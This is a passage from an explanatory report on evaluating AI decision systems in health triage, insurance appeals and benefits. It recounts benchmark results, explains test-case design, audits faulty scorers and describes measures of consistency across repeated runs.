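NEWS did better than two of the three AI scores and worse than the third. It had a higher AUROC than Epic's index and higher predictive values at both alert levels. NEWS and the Rothman Index had similar AUROCs, but NEWS alerts were more often right. eCARTv5 clearly outperformed NEWS. At the moderate level, it alerted staff to 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations, though its median warning time was shorter (22 hours versus 31).

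The warning times partly repeat the information in the column before them, because the researchers counted a missed patient as zero hours of warning. At the high level, the Rothman Index missed more than half of the patients who deteriorated, so its median warning time had to be zero.

Matching the scores' sensitivity on single readings does not match it over whole stays. At the moderate level, the Rothman Index and NEWS had almost the same sensitivity per reading, but over whole stays the Rothman Index flagged 71% of deteriorating patients and NEWS flagged 84%. MEWS could not be matched exactly even on single readings because it moves in whole points. Its nearest available threshold had a sensitivity of only 44%, which makes its predictive value look better than it should.

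Staff could also see the Rothman and Epic scores while treating patients, but the researchers calculated the other four afterwards. If a high Epic score led a nurse to act in time and the patient recovered on the ward, the study would count a useful alert as a false alarm. The results were similar at hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and at those that didn't, so this effect was probably small.

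*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* discloses that coauthors Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from their patent on eCART, the winning score, and that Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company that obtained US regulatory clearance for eCART.

There is little sign that this study put Epic's index at a disadvantage. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for the index across seven studies, although two-thirds of those patients came from this study. Epic's own figures from three sites average 0.80. The evidence for eCART is less independent. Its lead over NEWS was 0.066 in this study and 0.068 in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, but the latter was the developers' own test. A hospital considering buying eCART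 should look for a replication by people who don't profit from it.

Newer studies also find that machine learning beats points scores, but they differ on how much the improvement matters. Gim and colleagues tested DeepiCARS, a model that predicts cardiac arrest, on 30,487 intensive care admissions at a Korean hospital that was not involved in its development. For arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.72 for NEWS2. When all arrests and deaths were counted, DeepiCARS detected 37 percentage points more of the readings that preceded an event than NEWS2 did, with no more alarms. But NEWS2, like NEWS, is a weak baseline in intensive care, and two of the five authors work for the model's manufacturer.

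*Complex models, marginal benefits* (2025) covers 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals. A machine learning model predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which is based on the number of deaths correctly predicted, minus a penalty for false alarms. On that measure, the model's advantage was at most 1.8 extra correct predictions per 10,000 patients. A statistically clear lead in AUROC can therefore make little practical difference.

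### Recounting an 11-case benchmark

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) reports a much larger advantage from a much smaller test. The cases are appeals against a health insurer's refusal to approve a treatment. A system can uphold the refusal, overturn it fully or in part, or send it back because the insurer's notice was defective.

Seck's own system, Cognitive Core, is a hybrid that divides each decision into steps such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging the draft conclusion. A final step decides whether the answer can take effect or must wait for a human reviewer. The two baselines are prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model from 2025. One is named after ReAct, which normally alternates between reasoning and tool use in a loop, but this version makes only one model call. The other, Plan-and-Solve, makes one call to plan and one to decide.

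Seck reports 10 correct answers out of 11 for Cognitive Core, 6 for ReAct and 5 for Plan-and-Solve. The case-by-case marks in the same paper add up to 9, 5 and 4.

| Case | Reference answer | Cognitive Core | Held for review | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A001 | Overturn | Right | No | Right | Right |
| B004 | Overturn | Right | No | Right | Right |
| G005 | Overturn | Right | No | Right | Right |
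| C004 | Uphold | Right | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| G004 | Uphold | Right | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| D001 | Send back | Right | Yes | Right | Right |
| D003 | Send back | Right | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| B001 | Overturn in part | Wrong | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| E001 | Overturn in part | Right | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| C003 | Send back | Right | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| G003 | Uphold | Wrong | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
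| **Total** | | **9 right** | **7 held** | **5 right** | **4 right** |

Seck's text lists two errors by Cognitive Core, B001 and G003, which also leaves 9 correct answers. The text omits C003 from the baselines' errors, although the table marks both baselines wrong on it. The recount lowers every score by one, so the gaps between systems stay the same.

All three systems judged the same cases, so the appropriate test is a paired one. Cases that two systems both get right or both get wrong can't show which is better, so the test uses only the discordant cases, which exactly one of the two gets right. If the two systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to get a given discordant case right.

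Cognitive Core and ReAct have four discordant cases, all in Cognitive Core's favour. If the two systems were equally accurate, the probability of all four favouring the same system would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Against Plan-and-Solve there are five discordant cases, which gives 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Neither result reaches the usual standard of 0.05, which would take six discordant cases, all in the same direction. Seck acknowledges that 11 cases are too few for confidence in the accuracy figures.

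With so few cases, one disputed reference answer can change the result. In G003, Cognitive Core sent the case back because the insurer's notice was defective. Seck agrees the notice was defective but marks the answer wrong, even though a defective notice is the reason for sending the case back in D001, D003 and C003. If that answer counted as right, Cognitive Core would score 10 after all, and the two probabilities would fall to 0.0625 and 0.031.

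Seck puts more weight on silent errors. Cognitive Core made none, because it held both of its wrong answers for review. The paper counts five for ReAct and six for Plan-and-Solve, though the marks add up to six and seven. But Cognitive Core held seven of the 11 cases, and picking seven at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time (126 of 330 possible selections). Three of the four decisions it released were on overturn cases that every system got right.

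The baselines could not escalate to a human reviewer because their prompts offered only the four possible answers, so every wrong answer became a silent error. Sending a random seven of ReAct's 11 answers to a reviewer would have reduced its silent errors from six to about two, on average.

In other respects, the comparison is only partly fair. All three systems received the same case records and source documents, and Seck told the baselines that upholding a refusal was as valid as overturning it. But Cognitive Core's configuration assigns four of its nine kinds of step to a more capable model than the other five. Cognitive Core also took more than five minutes on each appeal for which Seck gives a time, while ReAct took at most one minute and Plan-and-Solve under a minute and a half.

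Seck chose the 11 cases, from a set of 26, to expose failures that Cognitive Core is meant to prevent. He also balanced the types of answer, because a system that always overturns would score 65% on a set with 65% overturn cases. That is a good reason, but balancing also widens the gap between the systems, since all three got every overturn case right. If each system kept its success rates on overturn cases and on the others, Cognitive Core would score about 91% and ReAct about 74% on a queue with 65% overturn cases, a gap roughly half as large as the one on the 11 cases.

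Seck defends the baselines as what a team without a specialised framework would build. This is a reasonable argument for comparing a long process with a short prompt, but it doesn't justify denying the baselines the option to escalate, because any such team could add "refer to a reviewer" to the permitted answers. A fairer test would give all three systems that option and the same limit on referrals, run them on the same model, and use new appeals chosen by someone else.

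## How are test cases chosen and their correct answers justified?

Seck's 11 insurance appeals showed how much a result can depend on who picks the cases and on one disputed answer. An evaluator settles the choice of cases and the reference answers before running any system. The cases need to cover the situations the system will face, including rare but seriously harmful ones, and an outsider should be able to check why each reference answer is correct.

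### Where cases come from

Past records contain the irrelevant letters, blank fields and contradictions of ordinary work, which people rarely think to include when they invent test cases. But records cover only the people an organisation dealt with. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) used 10,030 hospital records to test AI tools that tell patients how urgently they need care. Each record carried a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which most US emergency departments use and which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The hospital had admitted all these patients, so 60% were at level 1 or 2 and only 43 people (0.4%) were at level 4 or 5. A test on these records could hardly detect a tool that sends everybody with a minor complaint to the emergency department.

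Experts can fill such gaps by writing short case descriptions, called vignettes. The danger is that a vignette written for a test tends to include only the facts that matter. In *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues propose a framework based on representative design, in which researchers draw test situations from the environment they want to learn about.

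A third source is a program or language model that alters existing cases. This easily produces many contrast pairs, including pairs that differ only in an emotional story. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) generates matched patient charts, in some of which the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. Two clinicians reviewed 24 of the reference answers. One agreed with all 24 and the other with 22. In the two disputed cases, the reference answer was that the chart ruled a claim out, but the clinician thought it didn't contain enough evidence either way. Checks across a family of matched charts also caught errors that rerunning each task separately had missed.

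Incident reports, complaints and successful appeals record failures that evaluators might not think to test. A benefits agency, for example, can turn every refusal it had to reverse into a scenario. These cases don't show how often a failure happens, and they leave out errors that nobody noticed or reported. The evaluator should label each case with its source and report results for each source separately.

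### Covering the conditions and exceptions

To check coverage, an evaluator lists the rule's conditions and exceptions, adds known failures, and combines them. Ms Hale's benefit has three yes-or-no conditions: income within the limit, medical costs above 20% of income, and savings above $10,000. These make 2³ = 8 combinations, five of which should lead to a grant.

The number doubles with each extra condition, and ten conditions make 1,024 combinations. Software testers often settle for cases that include every *pair* of values, which takes as few as six cases for ten conditions. For Ms Hale's benefit it takes four:

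| Income within limit | High medical costs | High savings | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Grant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Grant |

A program that looked only at income would get all four right. Of the eight combinations, it fails only on Ms Hale's, in which income is above the limit, medical costs are high and savings are low. The evaluator should therefore test every combination of conditions that interact in the rule. Testing pairs is enough for circumstances that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the language of the application or the order of the documents.

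For each known failure, evaluators next add a case where it would change the answer. For this benefit, the failures include an overlooked cost that appears only in a letter, a weekly income entered as monthly, and a model that stops after the income test.

Boundary cases use values exactly at a limit and just past it. The rule requires costs to exceed 20% of income, so the correct decision would be to refuse if Ms Hale's costs were $430, exactly 20% of her income, and to grant if they were $431.

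Missing-information cases leave out a fact, such as the household's savings, and the correct response depends on the other facts. A household within the income limit qualifies whatever its savings, and one above the limit with low medical costs is ineligible regardless. The system needs to ask for the missing figure only when a household is above the limit and has high medical costs. Asking every household would delay payments to those that already qualify.

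### How engineers build scenarios for automated driving

Engineers who test automated vehicles have taken this procedure furthest. Fatal crashes are so rare that test cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to encounter enough of the situations that cause them, so engineers construct those situations instead. PEGASUS, a German research project, described each situation at three levels. A *functional* scenario describes it in words, such as a slower car cutting in from the next lane on a motorway. A *logical* scenario turns the description into variables with ranges, including each car's speed, the gap between the cars and the state of the road. A *concrete* scenario fixes one value for each variable so that a simulator can run it.

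Recorded traffic and crash reports show which values are realistic. Engineers sample from these ranges and add extra cases near the point where a crash becomes unavoidable, because good and mediocre systems behave differently there.

They also need a reference answer for each case, since even a perfect driver can't avoid every crash. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has a formula for cut-ins. Suppose the other car has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds and holds a steady, lower speed. The automated car must then avoid a collision if

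T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where T is the number of seconds until the cars would collide at their current speeds, measured as the other car enters the lane, and v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin needed to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before braking. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. A collision counts as a failure if the car had 1.3 seconds, but not if it had 1.0.

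The benefits agency could work the same way. Its functional scenario might be a household above the income limit that reports some medical costs outside the form. The logical scenario would give ranges for income, costs and savings. Ms Hale's application would be one concrete case among thousands, each with an answer computed from the rule. A hospital can't compute the correct answers for triage, because no formula determines how urgently a patient needs care. In both fields, the list of functional scenarios includes only situations that somebody thought of or recorded.

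### Why a balanced test set misleads about use

A test set built for coverage contains far more exceptions than an ordinary week's work. That helps to find faults, but it distorts positive predictive value, which shifts with the share of true cases, as the benefit example showed. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the shift is large:

| Per 1,000 cases | Half are true cases | 5% are true cases |
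|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 32% |

On the balanced set, nine flags in ten are correct. In use, two in three are false alarms. The evaluator should therefore take sensitivity and specificity from the balanced set and calculate the predictive value from the share of true cases in ordinary work. If p is that share, the positive predictive value is

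(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

This assumes that the test cases are about as difficult as real ones. A set with only obvious emergencies and obvious colds would inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

A random sample of ordinary work can miss rare but serious failures. Helzner (2026), in *AI Decision Evaluation*, describes an insurance system that matches past decisions at a high rate because most claims are routine, even though it weighs costs and risks in a way the insurer doesn't endorse. The difference matters only in unusual, serious claims, and a random sample may include few of them. An evaluator needs a random sample to estimate performance in use and a separate constructed set to look for dangerous failures, and shouldn't average their results.

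### Reference answers from rules and experts

Written rules give the firmest reference answers when the rules and the facts settle the case. Each answer should come with the provisions and facts it depends on, so that a reviewer can retrace the reasoning.

The question given to the system must also match the definition behind the reference answers. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and attach a probability to each, on 300 triage notes. The models were asked whether the patient required "immediate care", but the reference answers counted only level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) as immediate. Models reasonably said yes for many urgent patients at levels 2 and 3, and five configurations each scored 200 out of 300. When the question specified life-saving resuscitation, accuracy rose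 by 15 to 25 percentage points in the five larger models. The effect was smaller in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), where matching the question to the reference definition changed only 10 of 453 decisions.

Where no rule settles the case, evaluators usually ask experts. Two clinicians in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* rated the safety of triage advice on a six-point scale before discussing it. They gave the same score only 17.5% of the time, but were within one point of each other 92.5% of the time. An evaluator who keeps only the final agreed score loses this disagreement, which is a sign that some cases have no single right answer. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, allows for some of this variation with a separate scoring category for referrals that differ from the recorded one but still suit the patient.

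Experts can also write a *rubric*, a list of points for marking a free-text answer. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion is a true-or-false statement about one point in the answer and contains everything a marker needs to judge it. Weights run from −10 for a severe error to +10 for something essential. When independent experts reviewed the criteria, agreement on their validity was 93.9%.

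PRBench uses a language model as the marker. On 101 tasks, the researchers compared markers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.589 between two experts. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate.

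Adding up weighted points can hide a wrong decision. If a rubric for Ms Hale's case gave 10 points for the right decision and 20 for a clear explanation, a well-written but wrong refusal could score 67%. Evaluators should grade the system's decision as pass or fail and use the rubric only to score its reasons.

### When outcomes are known only for some cases

The decision itself often determines whether anyone sees the later outcome, which makes outcomes harder to use as correct answers, even though they seem more objective than expert opinion. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it releases them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

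Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of them default. A new model would also approve 700, but 100 of these are people the bank refused. Of the 600 approved by both, 50 defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have defaulted, so the model's default rate could be anywhere from 7% (50 of 700) to 21% (150 of 700). The bank's rate is 10%, so the records can't show whether the model or the bank is better.

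Estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants from those of similar approved applicants is risky. A loan officer may have approved someone with a weak file because the applicant explained it convincingly at interview. Refused applicants with the same file may have had no such explanation, and would have defaulted more often.

The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses. That is hard to justify in settings where a mistake could kill someone. Another method uses officers who differ in strictness. Suppose the bank assigns applicants to officers at random, and one officer approves 80% while another approves 60%. The evaluator takes the applicants the lenient officer approved and has the model reject the riskiest quarter of them, which lowers the approval rate to 60%. The evaluator then compares the default rate among the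 remaining applicants with the rate among those the strict officer approved. The bank knows the outcome for every applicant the model approves, but it still has no outcomes for people whom even the lenient officer refused.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* points out that in medicine, a patient's later outcome doesn't validate the first triage decision. Prompt treatment may have prevented the harm, as with the early warning scores.

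### Why agreement with the current system can't show improvement

The current system's decisions are the easiest reference answers to obtain, because the organisation already has them. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 decision models on synthetic and real cases in November 2026. The best models triaged 72.1% of the 233 synthetic cases correctly. The reference answers for the 10,000 real cases came from an existing triage algorithm, and the highest agreement with it was 56.1%.

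The 56.1% measures how often the model and the algorithm agreed. In the other 43.9% of cases, the model, the algorithm or both may have been wrong. A perfect model would agree with the algorithm only when the algorithm was right, so it would score 56.1% against an algorithm with 56.1% accuracy. If the algorithm were right 70% of the time, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 26% to 86%. The lower figure assumes that the algorithm was right whenever the two disagreed, and the upper figure assumes that the model was right whenever the algorithm was wrong.

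Existing algorithms vary too much in quality for their answers to be assumed correct. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, found that the accuracy of symptom-checking apps ranged from 11.5% to about 90%. Past human decisions are also an imperfect standard. The nurses who set the urgency levels in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* had information that the AI tools never received, so a tool could disagree with them even if it used the information it had well.

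To find out whether a new system is better than another, clinicians should judge a random sample of the cases where the two disagree, without knowing which system gave which answer. They should also judge some cases where the systems agree, because both can make the same mistake.

Bontrup concludes that decision models shouldn't replace triage engines. The synthetic cases support this conclusion better than the real ones do. The models were more promising for recognising emergencies early. Using a few basic facts and answers about warning signs, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.87. With a 5% error margin, it could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users.

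### An audit of nine policy benchmarks

Reference answers based on written rules can also be wrong, and so can the scorer, the program that compares answers with them. In November 2026, Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks in which a system applies a written policy to a case. They traced reference answers to the policy text, ran the reference programs and submitted specially written answers to the scorers. For three benchmarks, they also rescored saved answers from three models, so any change in the scores came from the benchmark.

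| Defect corrected | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing zero floor (RuleArena Tax, 300 cases) | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| Deleted decimal point and rejected zeros (LegalBench, 96 cases) | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| Missing answers left out of the average (ConditionalQA, 285 questions) | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

The RuleArena error concerned a tax form on which people subtract their credits from their tax and enter zero if the result is negative. The reference program left out the second step. In one case, the credits exceeded the tax by $1,090 and the rest of the form added $703, so the program calculated a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting the error changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and cut the gap between Haiku and Gemma from 14 cases to four. Rerunning the program would have reproduced the error,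 so somebody has to work out a sample of answers independently, starting from the form.

LegalBench's scorer deleted the decimal point before reading a number. When the reference answer was $259,487, it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, but it would have accepted $2,594.87. Its formula also could never accept an answer when the correct tax was zero. The benchmark's own 96 reference answers scored only 92, so scoring the answer key before testing a system can reveal a fault of this kind. Correcting both faults moved GPT6 Luna from first place to last.

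Scorers can also accept answers they should reject. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, an AI agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Replies with the right totals earned full credit even when they omitted the budget judgment or reversed it. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allowed at most one hour between requests, but its scorer accepted a two-hour gap because it applied a 24-hour limit. An evaluator should therefore also test the scorer with deliberately wrong or incomplete answers. In Ms Hale's case, a scorer that checked only for "$500" would accept a letter that added up her costs correctly and then refused her.

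ConditionalQA's scorer averaged scores only over the questions for which it found an answer. Gemma had no usable answer for 53 of the 285 questions, and leaving these out hid most of Haiku's lead over Gemma. Comparing the number of questions scored with the number asked would have revealed the omission.

PolicyGuardBench, which comes from different researchers than the PolicyGuard contract system, tests whether a model can tell if a web agent broke a policy. It contains 780 records that fall into 279 groups with identical inputs but opposite labels. A system that gives the same answer to the same input can't match both labels, so it must miss at least 61 labels on the stricter version's test set. Sorting the records by input reveals the conflicts but not which label is right, because the summary shown to the model may have left out the fact that distinguished the cases.

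A test case is also faulty if its input omits information needed to answer it. One LegalBench question was whether a tax amount followed from a statute, but the excerpt provided omitted the tax rates. A reviewer would notice this by trying to answer using only the text the system receives.

A faulty program can produce a correct answer. Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of the reference programs in DEONTICBENCH. One counted a taxpayer's father twice and omitted the taxpayer, which happened to give the right total of $4,000 in exemptions. An agency that reused the program for real cases would miscalculate exemptions for a taxpayer with no dependants. Changing one fact at a time, as in a contrast pair, can expose errors that cancel out.

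Faulty intermediate answers can also mislead the system under test. OpenExempt, a bankruptcy benchmark, gives models some amounts already worked out. In an adapted version of the task with 69 cases, Haiku got 50 right with the published amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and all 69 when given none.

Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks they could inspect, relied partly on language models to review the texts, and had no tax or legal experts check their findings. Their counts therefore show that these faults exist but don't measure how common they are across benchmarks. They also rejected some suspected errors as false alarms, so an evaluator should require evidence before changing a reference answer.

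### Versions and leakage

Correcting a test creates a new version, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. According to Xiao and Cai, an evaluator who corrects a reference answer or scorer can rescore the saved answers, but restoring a missing rule or clarifying the question changes the systems' input, so all of them have to run again. If nobody can establish the right answer, the evaluator can exclude the case, but should report the number of cases before and after the exclusion.

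*Leakage* occurs when a system has access to information that reveals the answers. The original PolicyGuardBench had 592 agent records in both its training and test sets. A later release removed the overlap but kept all the conflicting labels, so removing leakage does not by itself correct the answers. When developers generate variants of a case, they should put them all in the same set, because a near copy can also reveal the answer.

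Public tests can also end up in the training data of later models. Akyürek and colleagues keep some conversations private to detect this. Leakage within a single case is easier to prevent. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026), for example, restricts its inputs to information available at the first assessment.

### Cases that unfold step by step

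Most tests present the complete file at once, but a triage nurse learns the facts by asking questions. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models both ways. They used 425 emergency records, spread almost evenly across the five ESI levels, and nurse-patient conversations that language models had generated from those records. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Each model had to give an urgency level after the first four turns, in which the patient describes the main complaint, and again at four later points.

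The researchers scored the answers with a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily. Confusing level 1 with level 5 carries 16 times the penalty of confusing level 1 with level 2. Given the complete record, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.701 and the other models scored between 0.592 and 0.638. All six did worse on the conversations, where their scores generally stopped improving after the first four turns and some fell.

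Deleting the first four turns changed the scores throughout the conversation. Moving those turns to the end brought the scores back to normal once the models reached them, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. Relying on the main complaint has some justification, because the first two questions in the ESI procedure depend mostly on the complaint and the initial vital signs, but the models barely used anything that came afterwards.

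When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs from the later turns, so they had not overlooked them. They found more in the most urgent cases than in the least urgent. Yet in the four open models, the typical probability assigned to the correct level fell as the conversation went on, by about half in one model and five-sixths in another. Turning on extended reasoning helped only one of the small models.

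In a further test on 50 of the simulated conversations, the models and three clinicians could choose when to decide. The clinicians tended to wait longer and scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, while the best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to reach the right level, so facts lost in the simulation don't explain the models' poor results. But real conversations are messier, and a hospital would have to repeat the test with current models and its own mix of patients.

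Such a scenario needs a reference answer at every step, and the permitted answers must include "wait" or "ask". Ms Hale's form alone shows costs of $380, which is below the $430 she needs, so the right answer is to ask whether she has other medical costs. Once the letter arrives, the right answer is "grant". The scoring should also count delay, because a system that always waited for the last message would avoid early mistakes but delay help for patients who need it immediately.

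## Does the system decide the same way each time, and within the rules?

Running each scenario once and counting the decisions that match the reference answers doesn't show whether Ms Hale would get the same answer tomorrow, or whether a different surname would change it. Four further tests address such questions. Each needs its own score, because a system can pass one and fail another.

| Test | What the evaluator does with Ms Hale's application | What should happen |
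|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Submits it ten times unchanged | Every run gives the same decision |
| Irrelevant change | Changes her name, or puts the letter before the form | The decision stays the same |
| Relevant change | Lowers her taxi fares from $120 to $40 | The decision changes from grant to refuse |
| Hard constraint | Checks each run for anything the agency forbids, such as a refusal with no stated legal basis | No run breaks the constraint, even if its decision is right |

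Consistency alone is no merit, as the contract-review program that always answered "compliant" showed.

### Two systems with 90% accuracy

The usual measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the share of cases a system gets right on all of k runs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, write it as

pass^k = (1/n) × Σᵢ Πᵣ 1[ŷᵢᵣ = yᵢ]

where n is the number of cases, yᵢ is the reference answer for case i, and ŷᵢᵣ is the system's decision on that case in run r. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Multiplying over the k runs therefore gives 1 only if every run was right.

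Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time on a single run. System A has a 10% chance of error on every case, independently in each run. System B gets the same 10% of cases wrong in every run.

| Runs (k) | pass^k, System A | pass^k, System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

System A's figure at ten runs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real systems usually fall somewhere between the two.

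System B is not necessarily the better choice. An agency normally decides each application once, so either system would make about 100 errors per 1,000 applications. With System A, two people in identical circumstances would get different decisions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is hard to defend on appeal. But running System A three times on each application and taking the majority decision would raise its accuracy to about 97%.

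Voting does not reduce System B's errors, which may all fall on one group, such as people whose costs appear only in a letter. But a developer can reproduce those errors and try to fix them. Claude Opus 4.6 made errors of this kind in the spacecraft test, where the same seven wrong refusals recurred in all ten runs. PolicyGuard behaved more like System B than the prompts did, since requiring all ten runs to be correct lowered its score by only 1.3 points.

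Pass^k scores for different values of k aren't comparable, but an evaluator who has run each case ten times can still estimate pass^3. If the system got a case right in eight of the ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only correct answers, so the estimate for that case is 47%.

### Errors that repeat

Chatrath and colleagues also measured how often a system repeats a wrong answer. In their benchmark, AI agents search hospital records to answer audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The permitted verdicts are yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. The researchers ran five systems three times each on 148 cases, including extra cases with no yes-or-no answer.

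| System | Right all three times | Same wrong verdict three times | Verdict varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.2% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.8% | 15.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.5% | 18.9% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 20.9% | 31.1% |

The first two columns add up to how often the system agreed with itself. Depending on the system, between 48% and 64% of wrong verdicts came from cases where it gave the same wrong verdict three times. An agency that reran each case and sent a reviewer only the cases where the runs disagreed would miss those errors. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong on 27% of single runs and on 19% of the cases where all three runs agreed.

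Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the reference verdicts, which came mostly from a vote among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all given the full criteria. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 verdicts they checked. The three models' lead over the two GPT-5.6 systems may partly reflect their role in setting the answers.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that separates consistency from accuracy altogether. If p is the share of runs in which a system succeeds at a task, its *outcome consistency* on that task is

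(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. The result is 1 for a task the system always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0 for one it gets right half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. Since constant failure earns full marks, the figure is useful only next to accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare how a system reaches its result:

- *Action mix* is 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes.
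- *Action order* is 1 minus the average number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If one run reads the form, reads the letter and calculates, and another skips the letter, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.
- *Resource use* is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of quantities such as cost and time divided by their mean, averaged over those quantities.

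Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one with 165 general research tasks and the other with 26 airline customer-service tasks. Every model's outcomes were only modestly consistent from run to run, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The models chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. In a benefits system, a different order may be harmless unless a required check comes after the decision it was meant to inform.

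### The same verdict, different actions

A system that acts on its decisions can get the same score on every run while taking different actions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested for this with MedAgentBench, in which an agent looks up patient records and places medical orders. They ran 50 tasks five times with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at a low and a high randomness setting. For each task, they compared the contents and destination of the orders across the five runs.

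| Number of tasks | Qwen, low | Qwen, high | Llama, low | Llama, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run placed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Medical code, value, drug or dose differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail mark differed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

The last four rows count only tasks in which at least one run placed an order. With Llama at the high setting, the orders differed between runs in all 43 of those tasks, but the mark changed in only 21. In the other 22, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, although the agent might have ordered nothing in one run and the wrong thing in another.

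In 38 tasks across all four columns, the orders varied between runs but the mark did not. The agent failed every run in 36 of these tasks, and in the other two the orders differed only in a text label. The experiment therefore shows that weak agents fail in varying ways, but not that an agent can pass every run while ordering different treatments. Stronger models might vary much less.

The benchmark also hid some failures from the agent, because it never executes orders but reports success whenever it can parse the request. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to the record server at two addresses the agents had used. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. An agent that used the wrong address would therefore receive confirmation of an order that didn't exist, and would have no reason to try again.

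Setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. On the researchers' own computer, with one request at a time, repeated runs produced identical text in each of the 12 configurations. When the computer was also handling other requests, four of the 12 produced more than one version. An evaluator should therefore repeat runs under the load expected in use and compare everything the system does. For Ms Hale, that includes the amount of the benefit and the month it starts, as well as the word "grant".

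### A perfectly stable triage tool

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* shows that a perfect consistency score can be misleading. Its evaluation framework, SAFE-Triage, compares two tools that question patients and estimate their urgency on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. In the prompted tool, GPT-5.2 both asks the questions and estimates the urgency. In the other tool, a statistical formula sets the urgency level. The researchers call this tool "rule-augmented", but it has no rules that check or constrain a language model's estimate.

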